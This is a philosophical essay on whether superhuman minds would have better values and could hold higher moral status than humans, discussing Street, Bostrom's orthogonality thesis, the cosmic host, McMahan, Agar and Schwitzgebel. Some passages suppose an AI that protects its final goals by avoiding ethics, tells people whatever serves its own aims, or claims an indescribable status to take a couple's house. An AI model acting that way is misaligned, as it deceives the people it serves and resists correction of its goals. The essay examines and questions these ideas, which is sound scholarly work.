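| Total value in the universe | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Human share of the total | 100% | 0.0001% |
| Share of one person among 8 billion equals | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 8 quadrillion |

The calculation leaves out bad lives. If one civilization had a value of 10 and another had a value of −9, the total would be 1 and the better civilization's share would be 1,000 percent, which makes no sense. Adding the sizes of the two values, 10 and 9, would be better, since terrible suffering deserves at least as much attention as happiness.

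Kahane adds that being alone in the universe might also increase our value, as a damaged antique statue is worth more if it is the only one of its kind. If so, the human value in the first column should be more than 1. This seems plausible for human art and knowledge, but much less plausible for a headache, which surely does not hurt more, or matter more to the person who has it, if there is no one elsewhere in the universe.

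Kahane's argument also requires that lifeless things have little or no value. Some people think that a canyon is valuable even if nobody ever sees it, and the universe may contain trillions of canyons. Kahane finds it absurd that their total beauty might outweigh all the suffering on Earth. He suggests that their value either depends on someone appreciating them or is so inferior that no quantity of it could outweigh the value of sentient life. The second option treats canyons as Mill treats lower pleasures. A superhuman mind might similarly claim that no number of human lives could outweigh the value of its own, although whether its life could matter more than ours is a separate question.

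### A share of the total and a life of one's own

As the last row of the table shows, a single person has a tiny share even if humanity is alone in the universe. Kahane accepts this. He thinks humanity may turn out to be the most important thing in the universe, but that each of us is insignificant because there are so many other people, which we already knew without astronomy.

A person's share of the total does not measure how good her life is for her. Discovering a million civilizations would cut everyone's share to a millionth without making anyone's life worse, and a doctor who relieved a patient's pain would do as much good as before. The couple asked whether their marriage was good for them. If the mind replied that the marriage was of no importance, it might be right about their share of the total, but it would not have answered their question.

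A small share might still matter if it meant that nobody should pay attention to human lives. Human attention is scarce, and someone thinking about a stain on their suit is not helping the wounded. Kahane denies that this is the whole explanation, because he thinks some things deserve no attention at all when we see them beside something horrific. But if a mind could give the wounded its full attention and also clean the suit, without either task delaying the other, it is hard to see what would be wrong with cleaning it. Such a mind would have less excuse than we have for ignoring an unhappy marriage.

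## Whether greater intelligence brings better judgement of value

A superhuman mind with plenty of time for the couple might still advise them badly because it might have bad values. Some philosophers expect its values to be better than ours. Most of them accept moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. They expect a more intelligent mind to discover more of these truths, just as it would discover more truths of physics. Their opponents either deny that such truths exist or doubt that knowing one would make a mind act on it. A swindler can know that robbing widows is wrong and still rob them. Similarly, a mind that knew the truth about the marriage but did not care about the couple might tell them whatever served its own aims.

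### Reflection that widens concern

Henry Sidgwick thought that careful reflection shows some moral principles to be self-evident. According to one of them, universal benevolence, one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". A man might arrive at this by noticing that his toothache is bad because of how it feels, and that a stranger's toothache feels the same, so his own doesn't seem worse just because it is his.

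But Sidgwick also found it reasonable for people to pursue their own good, and he could not say what reason requires when the two aims conflict. He called this the dualism of practical reason. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that we can resolve it in favour of impartiality, a case they develop in their book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014).

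De Lazari-Radek and Singer ask where each belief came from. Suikkanen notes in a review of their book that people were already arguing in Sidgwick's time that an intuition is unreliable if evolution explains why we have it. Evolution easily explains why people favour themselves and their children, since ancestors who did so left more descendants. It is harder to see how it could explain the belief that a stranger on another continent matters just as much. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think this belief comes from a general ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful but can also reach conclusions that don't help survival, as it does in particle physics.

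If this is right, a superhuman mind should see the truth of universal benevolence at least as clearly as we do, and might apply it with less bias. The couple might not like the result. An impartial mind could advise them to stay together because a divorce would use up money they would otherwise give to charity. It would be right about what was best overall, but it would not put the couple's interests first.

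Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, objects that the argument undermines too many beliefs. Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. For that we need further beliefs, such as the belief that pain is bad. Few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution, since creatures that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation undermines our preference for our own children, it also undermines our belief that pain is bad, and then universal benevolence gives us nothing to promote.

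De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that if evolution explains every theory of what is good for people, no theory is weakened relative to the others. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about why their leader is great and then discover that they admire him only because somebody brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great at all, rather than resume their disagreement.

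A realist could reply that we know pain is bad by feeling it, so it doesn't matter how the belief evolved. Kahane thinks that if any defence of this belief succeeds, the argument against partiality fails. That is less obvious, because pain seems bad to whoever is in it, but a parent's great love for her daughter does not in itself make other people's daughters seem to matter less. Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, finds the utilitarian's reasons more stable than the egoist's, but recommends a more sceptical approach to the whole subject.

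### Sisters who kill their brothers

Reflection can widen concern only if the concern it starts from is worth widening. In *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive-bees. He had little doubt that unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would think of interfering.

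Darwin argued that a social animal with an intellect as developed as ours need not have the same moral sense. He imagined creatures with human-level intelligence that differed from us only in their way of life. He thought they would still have a conscience, but a different one, just as different animals have some sense of beauty but admire different things.

A realist can accept part of this. If a hive could not feed all its males through the winter, the principle of doing what is best for everyone might require different acts in a hive and in a village. But killing a brother would then be a regrettable necessity, whereas the sisters in Darwin's example think it sacred.

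### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned thoughts like Darwin's into an argument against realism:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
2. A realist must say either that this influence had nothing to do with independent truths about value, or that it led our ancestors towards them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, only luck could have made our values right, so most of them are probably wrong.
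4. If it led our ancestors towards them, grasping these truths must have helped our ancestors to reproduce. But there is a better explanation of our values that makes no use of such truths.
5. So realists have no acceptable account of how our values came to be related to the truth.

To support the first step, Street points out that people in very different cultures think they have reason to stay alive, help their families and return favours. Creatures who saw a favour as a reason to harm the giver would have fared badly. She argues that selection shaped simpler urges, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that our own urges of this kind influenced the judgements people later put into words. She does not claim that anybody inherits complete moral judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called upon to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not resent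 them for it. She admits that the biology is speculative, but her argument needs only its broad outline to be correct.

She illustrates the third step with someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might get there, but only by accident. If there were just 20 independent yes-or-no questions about value, and selection had in effect determined the answer to each by coin toss, the chance of getting at least 15 right would be about 2 percent.

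Realists may reply that people have corrected their values by reflecting on them. Street answers that when we reflect on our values, we can test them only against the facts and our other values. If nearly all our values were wrong to begin with, reflection would remove the inconsistencies and leave most of the errors. The creatures who repay favours with harm could make their values consistent in the same way. A superhuman mind would be far better at finding inconsistencies and factual mistakes, but if it began with a lion's values, it might end with a more consistent version of them.

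De Lazari-Radek and Singer disagree because they think that reason itself supplies at least one judgement about value. The toothache example shows why this is hard to establish. The man reasoned from his own pain to the stranger's, but he started from the belief that his own pain was bad, which is the sort of belief that evolution explains. He may have learned from reasoning that he should treat like cases alike, but not which cases were bad.

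On the fourth step, a realist might say that humans evolved to recognize reasons as cheetahs evolved to run fast, a possibility Derek Parfit raised. Street asks how recognizing reasons would have helped. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but moral truths pose no such physical danger to those who fail to notice them. Her simpler explanation is that parents who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. This also accounts for tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist who thinks these tendencies are mistaken can hardly explain them by saying that our ancestors recognized the truth.

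Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that selection favoured true moral beliefs and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies to Street by considering what follows if a claim about value is true and what follows if it is false. If pain really is bad, for example, then evolution gave us a true belief by making us think so, whether or not it favoured the belief for being true. If the claim is false, he argues, the realist can defend the other side of Street's dilemma. However, one of the sisters Darwin imagined could also assume that killing brothers is good and conclude that evolution gave her a true belief. The reply therefore shows that a realist's beliefs can be consistent, but gives a neutral observer no reason to prefer them to the sister's.

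Street concludes that what is valuable ultimately depends on the attitudes of those who value things. On this view, a superhuman mind could still correct the couple, much as Lonnie's ideal advisor corrected him about the milk. It might see that they would not want to stay married if they knew certain facts. But it could not discover that everything they would care about after full reflection was worthless.

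### Clever minds with any goal

Even if there are truths about value, a mind might be indifferent to them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. According to this thesis, a mind might be vastly more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

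Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal. A program that finds the quickest route to a hospital can also find the quickest route away from a bank robbery, and improving the program would make it better at both. There are minor exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be unintelligent would probably not stay intelligent for long.

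The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how common each kind would be. A superhuman mind based on a copy of a human brain might keep some human motives. But Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine whose goal was to count sand than one with human values.

The thesis is compatible with moral realism, though people sometimes take it to imply that there are no moral truths. Even if causing needless pain is wrong whatever anyone thinks, a mind could know this and not care, as a historian can know every rule of a dead religion without feeling bound by any of them. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, which would explain how this is possible.

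Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent mind might never form them. Bostrom considers Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the man could still be brilliant at planning, and would schedule his most painful dental work for Tuesdays.

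Much here depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence. A realist may answer that wisdom includes judging which goals are worth having, and that a mind without this ability is more powerful than ours but not better. That may be a good use of the word "wisdom", but the couple still cannot infer from the mind's accurate forecasts that it is wise.

A moral realist has a better reply if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them. A mind excellent at discovering every other kind of truth would presumably discover these too, and would then care about them. Many of the combinations of intelligence and goals on Bostrom's graph would therefore be impossible. Bostrom answers that understanding moral truths might require a separate faculty, which a superb planner could lack. Neither side has shown whether a mind superhuman at everything else could continue to lack it.

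Bostrom also argues that most minds would have a reason to protect their final goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps wanting to. The mind that counts sand would have a reason not to study ethics if it foresaw that doing so would give it other goals. A mind that wanted to become more compassionate would have a reason to study ethics if it expected that to help. So even if understanding a moral truth would change the goals of any mind, some minds might deliberately avoid understanding it.

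### Another community's "ought"

The philosopher Matti Eklund thinks a problem would remain even if there were moral truths and every mind wanted to do what it ought to do. He raised it in his book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) and restates it in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026). He imagines a community that uses a word as we use "ought", to decide what to do and to criticize people who do otherwise. But the word applies to different acts, so Eklund writes it as "ought*".

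Darwin's sisters would be such a community if what they ought* to do were whatever keeps the hive strong. It could then be true both that they ought* to kill their brothers and that they ought not to, because the two words mean different things. We would like to add that the sisters ought to guide their lives by "ought", but they can reply just as truly that we ought* to guide ours by "ought*".

Tristram McPherson's review of *Choosing Normative Concepts* illustrates the same difficulty with a character called Bad Guy, who does terrible things and lives up perfectly to his own community's standards. He uses those standards to settle what to do, just as we use ours. If they were only the rules of a horrible game, we could criticize him for playing it. As it is, he can answer any criticism we make with a matching one in his own terms. McPherson calls this symmetry alarming.

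Street asked how we could know the truths about value. Here both communities may know all of them, yet each is guided by different ones. Some realists can accept this and ask nothing further. Eklund says it is a problem for the "ardent realist", who thinks reality itself favours some acts over others. His own view may be that there is nothing further to ask.

An ardent realist might say that our "ought" is the right one to use because it is privileged in some way. If "privileged" means that we ought to use it, the other community can say that theirs is privileged*, meaning that they ought* to use it, so this doesn't settle which word is the right one to use. If "privileged" means something purely descriptive, such as being more fundamental in nature, we can still wonder why anyone should follow the more fundamental word.

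The ardent realist might instead deny that there could be such a community. Perhaps any word that people use to settle what to do must refer to the same acts as our "ought". The sisters would then have false beliefs about what they ought to do, which is what most realists wanted to say. But it is hard to see how that use could determine what the word refers to, and on several leading theories, reference also depends on factors such as what causes people to use the word. Even if the proposal worked, a more exotic community might have a system of concepts in which none matched our "ought".

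Another option is to say that one concept is privileged in a way that nobody can express, which would be an ineffable fact in the sense used earlier. Eklund considers this option rather desperate, since nobody could even think about what was in dispute.

McPherson thinks Eklund argues too quickly, and complains that he gives a single paragraph to the reply that only our concepts pick out genuinely normative properties. Another review, *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2019), suggests that ardent realists should start from the way moral demands strike us as authoritative. But the sisters' duty would presumably feel just as authoritative to them.

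The couple's problem has a partial solution. A superhuman mind might correctly tell them that their marriage was a mistake*, by some standard that no human uses, and they could believe this without any reason to act on it. But they can ask it to use "mistake" in their own sense. If it understands that sense and is honest, they don't need to know whether their concept is objectively better than others.

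### The cosmic host

If many superhuman minds had reached the same values independently, that might be some evidence that those values are sound. Bostrom's draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) uses the term "cosmic host" for the being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. There may also be other universes, a god, or someone running a computer simulation that we live in. Humans might also create members of the host by building superintelligent machines.

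The members might share norms. Advanced societies might come to want similar things as they develop, or they might make agreements. Bostrom thinks that they could sometimes cooperate without any contact, if each worked out what the others would do and acted accordingly. He suggests several reasons for humans to respect such norms:

- The host might treat us better or worse depending on how we behave.
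- Morality might partly consist of these norms, or of an idealized version of them.
- We might owe the host some deference, as a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if all the others have asked for it.
- If moral truths do not depend on anyone's wishes, the host would probably know them better than we do. It would surpass us in almost every other subject, and we have no reason to think that our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, is unusually reliable in this one.

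He concludes that humans should be humble, and that any superintelligence they build should be a cooperative "good cosmic citizen". He also suspects that the host would want humans to build superintelligence, and would dislike delays that made them much more likely never to build it.

The last reason on the list is a good one if realism is true, but it depends on why the host's members agree. Civilizations that last and spread may share norms because those norms help them last and spread, in which case Street's argument would apply to the host as well. Birds and chimpanzees both look after their young, and we do not treat this agreement as evidence of a moral truth that both have noticed. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also gives little reason to expect advanced minds to share final goals. He says only that they might, because similar causes could have shaped them.

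*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on LessWrong, asks whether Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host is mostly unfalsifiable. It argues that Bostrom needs better support for his assumptions about what advanced minds would want, whether they would expand and whether they would come to think alike.

Another difficulty is that nobody has heard from the host, whereas the passenger on the train knows what the others want because they have asked. Bostrom suggests considering how a disinterested observer would see things, and keeping our options open until we know more. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't depend on aliens, and Sidgwick could have given it. The host's unknown wishes may count for or against any more specific action, just as the unseen consequences of untying the child in the woods may be good or bad.

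Deference has limits even when we know the host's wishes. In another of Bostrom's examples, an immigrant may have a moral reason to obey laws that she thinks are mildly harmful. Few people would say the same about a law that required her to kill her brother. We would have to use our own values to decide where to stop deferring, even on questions where the host thought those values were mistaken.

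### What people do to pigs

Humans are one example of a more intelligent species with power over others. In 1379 a court in Burgundy tried a herd of pigs for trampling a child, executed three of them and pardoned the rest. People no longer put pigs on trial, but they slaughter roughly 1.5 billion of them a year.

Humans are much more intelligent than pigs and know a good deal about what distresses them, yet factory farms have kept sows in crates too narrow to turn around in. This looks like evidence for the orthogonality thesis. People already wanted cheaper meat, and intelligence made it possible to produce it. The attitude behind this treatment also fits Street's account. She thinks people regard killing a human as far more serious than killing an animal because ancestors with this attitude had more descendants.

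Realists can point to growing concern for animals. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 and banned bear-baiting in 1835, and the European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens in 2012. Some people have stopped eating meat because of an argument in a book, often Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). Hens are not our relatives and do not return favours, so it is hard to see how natural selection could have directly favoured concern for them. Such concern may be a side effect of tenderness towards human infants, but that explains pity for a calf much better than it explains cage regulations.

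Neither record is a good test of how intelligence affects values. People in 1822 were presumably born with about the same abilities as people in 1379, so the change must have come from something else, such as wealth, law or the arguments people had heard. If arguments were among the causes, that helps the realist's case, but an argument can also work by appealing to sympathy that people already feel. Comparing species doesn't settle the matter either. A fox in a henhouse may kill far more birds than it can eat, and it lacks the ability to build a factory farm. Greater intelligence has let humans do both more harm and more good to animals than any fox could.

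The record is better evidence about whether people act on their moral beliefs. Many people believe that factory farming is wrong and still buy what it produces. They care about the issue and may sign petitions or pay a little more for eggs, but they usually buy according to habit and price. Concern for animals seems to have changed behaviour most where people had least to give up, as with bear-baiting, which was easier to abandon than eating meat.

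A realist may say that people will do better after more reflection. That is possible, but the same could be said of any record, however bad. The record also comes from a single species that evolved eating meat. A superhuman mind that wanted nothing from us might have less reason to harm us than we have to harm pigs, but it might also lack the sympathy that led some people to object to harming them.

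## Whether greater minds could matter more than humans

People who eat pork rarely think they are wronging pigs, because most of them believe a pig matters less than a person. A superhuman mind might likewise believe that our happiness matters little compared with its own. This would be a claim about moral status, the degree to which a being's interests count morally for its own sake. It goes further than the claim that humans have little cosmic significance, which would not permit anyone to sacrifice us.

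Moral status also differs from virtue. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) distinguishes raising a being's status, which means others must treat it better, from improving how it treats others. A superhuman mind could have high moral status and still cheat others.

### Thresholds and slopes

A being's moral status might depend on its capacities in two main ways. There might be a threshold above which all beings have the same status, just as everyone who passes a driving test may use the same roads, whatever their score. Or status might keep increasing as a being's capacities increase.

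Suppose the relevant capacity is the ability to act for reasons. On the threshold model, everyone with enough of this ability counts equally, so the superhuman mind would count the same as the husband or the wife. On the graded model, status rises with the ability, so the mind would count for far more than either of them, but a level-headed accountant would also count for more than her impulsive brother. The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes a view of this kind in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) and adds, "I know of no one who holds such a view."

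Both models have trouble with severe cognitive disability. McMahan considers humans who are conscious but whose capacities and potential are no higher than those of the most developed animals. The philosopher Eva Kittay has questioned what it means to suppose that such people exist. On the graded model, they would count for less than other humans. On the threshold model, a high threshold would exclude them, while one low enough to include them would also include chimpanzees. Most people reject all of these implications. McMahan thinks most would allow a surgeon to kill an adult chimpanzee if its organs could save a human, but nobody would suggest killing a human with the same capacities, even to save several others.

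We could avoid the difficulty by saying that moral status comes from being human. McMahan doubts this, partly because many people who accept that an embryo is human still think it is acceptable for scientists to use it in research. He also finds it odd that we might need a biologist to tell us whether our enhanced descendants were still our equals.

| What status depends on | A superhuman mind | A human with very severe cognitive disabilities |
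|---|---|---|
| Having enough of some capacity | Equal to an ordinary adult | Equal only if the threshold is low, and then some animals are equal too |
| How much of the capacity one has | Far above an ordinary adult | Below an ordinary adult |
| Being human | Lacks this ground for status | Equal to an ordinary adult |

McMahan says that the philosophers who first compared people with these disabilities to animals wanted to improve the treatment of animals, not to lower anyone's status. He thinks that, to be consistent, those who campaign for these people's rights should become vegetarians. The comparison also means that anyone who uses the graded model to put a superhuman mind above us because it can do more has to explain why the same reasoning does not put some humans below others.

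### Buchanan's defence of the threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan defends the threshold in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He assumes that all beings with the characteristics that make someone a person have the same status. In Agar's example, engineers who gave a sheep the mental powers of a human would raise its status, because the sheep would become a person. Buchanan thinks that if engineers increased a human's mental powers by as much, they would produce only an enhanced person. People already differ greatly in how well they reason, and we do not rank their lives by that ability.

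Buchanan also asks what a status above personhood would be based on. He warns against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence", but finds the claim of a higher status unconvincing until someone describes its threshold.

The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas distinguished two kinds of threshold, both consistent with the equality of all existing people. With a strong threshold, no improvement beyond it changes moral status. With a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but a very large one might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a Spanish school with introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, and learning a little more vocabulary will not move most of them to the advanced class, but learning a great deal more will.

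Everyone we know might be in the intermediate class, so we cannot infer from human equality which kind of threshold we have passed. This answers Buchanan's argument from human variety but does not show that an advanced class exists. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* makes the stronger claim that people who base status on respect for persons are committed to a higher threshold for radically enhanced persons.

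### How many lives outweigh one

Inviolability, the moral protection against being sacrificed for the benefit of others, comes in degrees, so another being could have more of it than we do. Many people think that persons are fully inviolable, which would seem to mean that nothing could rank above them. McMahan replies that few people believe this without exception, since most would allow the killing of one innocent person if it were the only way to stop the murder of a very large number.

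McMahan considers absolute prohibitions arbitrary. If torture is absolutely wrong, nobody may commit the mildest act that counts as torture, even to prevent a catastrophe, but somebody may commit an act that is very slightly less bad for the victim and doesn't count as torture. A threshold of moral status might seem arbitrary in a similar way, since two beings that barely differ in how well they reason might fall on opposite sides of it. McMahan's own objection to a single threshold, with all humans above it and all animals below it, is that it seems "too congenial to be true", and he suspects self-interest or favouritism.

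McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. If we may kill one innocent person only to save about 1,000 others from murder, he finds it plausible that we could kill one person to save 950 supra-persons, or perhaps 900. To justify killing one supra-person, we might have to save 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

On these figures, higher status would change very little. A woman living among supra-persons would be safe unless hundreds of them faced death and killing her was the only way to save them. We give pigs nothing like this protection, since we don't require that 900 people be starving before we kill one. Even if a superhuman mind has higher status than we do, we would need to know how much higher before we could say what it may do to us.

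McMahan partly agrees with Buchanan that having more of our existing capacities would probably not be enough for a higher moral status. Our own status seems to rest on abilities that differ in kind from those of animals, even if they developed gradually. A supra-person might likewise have a new kind of ability. McMahan suggests that it might have the stronger form of free will that many people believe we have but that we may lack. Or it might experience other people's feelings directly while also thinking about them from its own point of view, which could make it a better moral agent than empathy makes us.

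McMahan concedes that these speculations prove nothing, but they at least meet Buchanan's request for a description. Still, it is not obvious why either ability should give the supra-person's own interests more weight. A nurse who could feel every patient's pain might be exceptionally good at her job, and we would have reason to protect her for her patients' sake, but her own broken leg would hurt no more than anyone else's.

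### From stones to something higher

Agar tries to show that statuses higher than ours probably exist even if we cannot describe them. He calls beings with such a status "post-persons". If a form of practical reasoning sets them apart, he argues, then anyone who really understood it could do it, at least badly, and would already be a post-person. He compares this to understanding Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent system of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Someone who truly understands the proof can write out its main steps, not just repeat its conclusion.

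However, we can describe an ability without having it. "Able to prove Gödel's theorem" clearly describes some people, even to those who could never follow the proof. Agar himself says that we can easily imagine a mind that memorizes the twenty-volume *Oxford English Dictionary* in minutes. At most, his argument explains why we might not see the importance of a post-person's ability. That is a serious difficulty, but it is different from being unable to say what the ability is.

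His positive argument starts from three levels of status:

- A stone has none, and nobody should save a stone from a burning building and leave a cat inside.
- A sheep or a toad counts for its own sake, but less than a person does.
- A person counts for more than either.

Agar thinks there is probably a fourth level if three exist within the range of minds we know and minds could improve without limit beyond that range. He compares this with the search for intelligent life elsewhere, which relies on only one known example, and considers his argument stronger because it relies on three.

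Some patterns continue in this way and others do not. Someone who knew only ice, water and steam might guess that further heating would produce something new, and it does eventually produce a plasma. But a number that rises from negative to zero to positive never reaches a fourth category, however large it becomes. To know which case moral status resembles, we would have to know why the existing steps occur. A toad has interests, which a stone lacks, and a person can also reason about what to do, but we cannot infer from either step what would come next. Agar also puts sheep and toads on the same level, although a sheep can do much that a toad cannot, so by his own account large improvements sometimes make no difference to status.

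### Letting the greater mind decide

Agar thinks we should let more capable minds judge whether higher statuses exist, much as students defer to mathematicians. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999…, with the nines going on forever, equals 1, but he believes it because people better at mathematics say so.

Anyone who doubts that 0.999… equals 1 can check it in a few lines. If *x* is 0.999…, then 10*x* is 9.999…. Subtracting the first from the second gives 9*x* = 9, so *x* is 1. A stricter proof has to define an endless decimal, but students can follow that too. Mathematicians have earned our trust partly by giving many such explanations. A post-person's claim to higher status would come without an explanation, because on Agar's view we could not understand one.

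The mind would also be judging its own status. Agar requires it to be sincere, but many aristocrats sincerely believed that they mattered more than their servants, and could give learned arguments for it. Agreement from minds with nothing to gain would be better evidence. The most credible testimony might come from a superhuman mind that ranked itself below some other kind of being, or one that looked for a reason to rank itself above us and reported finding none.

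### Why Agar would not create post-persons

Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons, even if they always treated us as morality required.

Agar distinguishes emergencies, where someone has to die to prevent a much greater loss, from opportunities, where a death would bring others a great benefit. We accept some sacrifices in emergencies, but we do not allow doctors to kill a person in an experiment, however useful the results would be. He suggests that people may have this protection either because they can reason about what to do, which would still be true if post-persons existed, or because nobody ranks above them, which would no longer be true.

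He thinks the second explanation fits our practice better. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we kill rhesus monkeys in research on human diseases. In each case, a being of higher status benefits from the destruction of something lower. If this pattern continued, post-persons could rightly experiment on us to cure their own illnesses. We would not get much in return, either. A hospital would not put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for a Parkinson's treatment, even if experiments on monkeys had made the treatment possible.

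Our complaint would then be against whoever created the post-persons. Nobody has a duty to create them, so Agar thinks we should avoid the risk, just as we should avoid a moderate risk of disastrous climate change.

Some people who accept that humans have a higher moral status than monkeys still think that many experiments on monkeys are wrong. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, uses this point against Agar, who assumes that post-persons never mistreat anyone. Since humans often mistreat monkeys, Douglas argues, the fair comparison is with a world in which humans treat animals only as morality permits. Animals might be no worse off in that world than if humans had never existed, especially if morality required us to compensate them for any harm.

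Douglas adds that harm to us might be outweighed even if nobody compensated us. He imagines a world with all the present animals but no people, and a godlike observer who can add people to it. This would make the other animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas does not find it at all clear that adding them would be wrong, and the same may be true of adding post-persons to a world of people. If some existing people became post-persons, they would benefit too.

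His example is persuasive, but we are hardly neutral about it, since we are the people the observer would add. The observer also loses nothing, whereas a company that created post-persons would put billions of people at risk without their consent. We usually think a greater total good is not enough to justify that. Agar's case for caution therefore survives Douglas's objection in part, but it depends on Agar's doubtful claim that having the highest moral status is what protects us.

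### Schwitzgebel's three routes

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, describes three ways in which a being might come to matter more than a human.

The most straightforward way for a being to matter more than humans is to have far more of something we already value. It might feel much greater pleasure than we do, reason much better, or have richer friendships and more creative work. Schwitzgebel objects that we do not apply this rule to one another. A moody man who feels intense joy and misery does not deserve more consideration than his placid sister. If a certain level of a capacity is enough for full moral status, a superhuman being might far exceed it and still be only our equal. To rank above us, it would need so much more of the capacity that it differed from us in kind. Otherwise, it might deserve greater weight in practice while its formal status equalled ours.

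A being might also have some capacity that we cannot conceive of. A sea turtle can feel pleasure and pain but cannot consider whether an act is right, while humans can do both. Schwitzgebel suggests that another being might have these two capacities and a further one that raises it above both humans and sea turtles. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters can rule this out, but someone who already thinks that several different things matter has no clear reason to believe that humans have all of them.

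Schwitzgebel's remaining possibility is that we could not count the beings concerned. One person normally counts as one, but an artificial mind might split into a hundred copies and later merge again. If each copy counts as a person, the mind can give itself a hundred votes in an election or a hundred places in the queue for a hospital bed. But if all the copies count as one, deleting 99 of them harms nobody, which seems wrong if they have had different experiences since the split. Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no definite answer, and that we might treat such a mind as one person for some purposes and as more for others. This could give it more weight than a human even if nobody had judged it superior. A sensible rule would probably depend on what was at stake. For example, each copy could have a claim not to suffer, while the hundred together had one vote.

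### Yielding to a property nobody can describe

Suppose the superhuman mind tells the couple that it has Z, and that they should therefore give up their house to make room for its machinery. They cannot say what Z is, and the mind tells them that no human could.

The mind might be telling the truth. If Z raises its status, the couple may have a reason to move out that they cannot recognize, just as Lonnie had a reason to avoid milk before he knew that he was dehydrated. But they can act on such a reason only if they have evidence for it, and it is hard to see what that evidence would be. The mind's power is evidence that it differs from them in many ways, but not that any of these differences matters morally.

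The couple could try to allow for the possibility, but they would need some reason to connect the unknown property Z with this particular mind. Suppose they gave a 1 percent chance to the mind's having Z and counting 1,000 times as much as a person, and a 99 percent chance to its counting the same as a person. On average it would count about 11 times as much, which would seem to be a strong reason to hand over the house. If they know nothing about Z, however, they can say the same about their goldfish, the oak tree outside, or each other.

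Schwitzgebel's comparison with turtles gives a weak reason to take Z seriously as a possibility. Humans have abilities that turtles cannot conceive of, and some of these seem to matter morally, so a mind far beyond ours might also have some that matter. The comparison doesn't show how probable Z is, or whether Z would give the mind a claim to the couple's house. A turtle has no duty to make way for us, because it cannot understand that we have claims on it. If the couple are as unable to understand Z as the turtle is to understand ethics, the mind could hardly blame them for staying.

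The couple's position would improve if the mind could explain even part of what Z does. It might say that having Z makes a certain kind of loss much worse, and describe how others like it behave after such a loss. The couple could then compare this with grief, which they understand. But the more the mind could explain, the less it would be relying on a property humans can't conceive of. A wholly indescribable property is therefore a reason to be modest about whether humans have the highest possible status, but a very poor reason to obey anyone who claims to have such a property.

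### More status or more to gain

Two beings can deserve different treatment without differing in moral status. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) describes genetically engineered mice with three-colour vision, better memories and lifespans up to 65 percent longer than those of other mice. A mouse with three-colour vision might enjoy a brightly coloured cage that would do nothing for an ordinary mouse. A keeper could give the coloured cage to the engineered mouse and still believe that both mice matter equally.

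A digital mind could have a stronger claim to help than a human either because it has higher moral status or because it has more at stake. Suppose a human and a digital mind have equally bad headaches, and there is only one cure. If the digital mind has higher status, it should get the cure. If the two have the same status, the fair way to decide is to toss a coin. But if the digital mind's headache is fifty times worse, it should probably get the cure even if their status is the same.

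Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe digital minds that could gain more well-being than humans from the same resources. Suppose, for example, that one unit of electricity gives a human one unit of well-being and a digital mind fifty, and that there are 100 units of electricity to share. An equal split would produce 50 units of well-being for the human and 2,500 for the digital mind, a total of 2,550. Giving all the electricity to the digital mind would produce 5,000. Someone who wanted only the largest total would therefore give the human nothing, even though they counted a unit of human well-being the same as any other.

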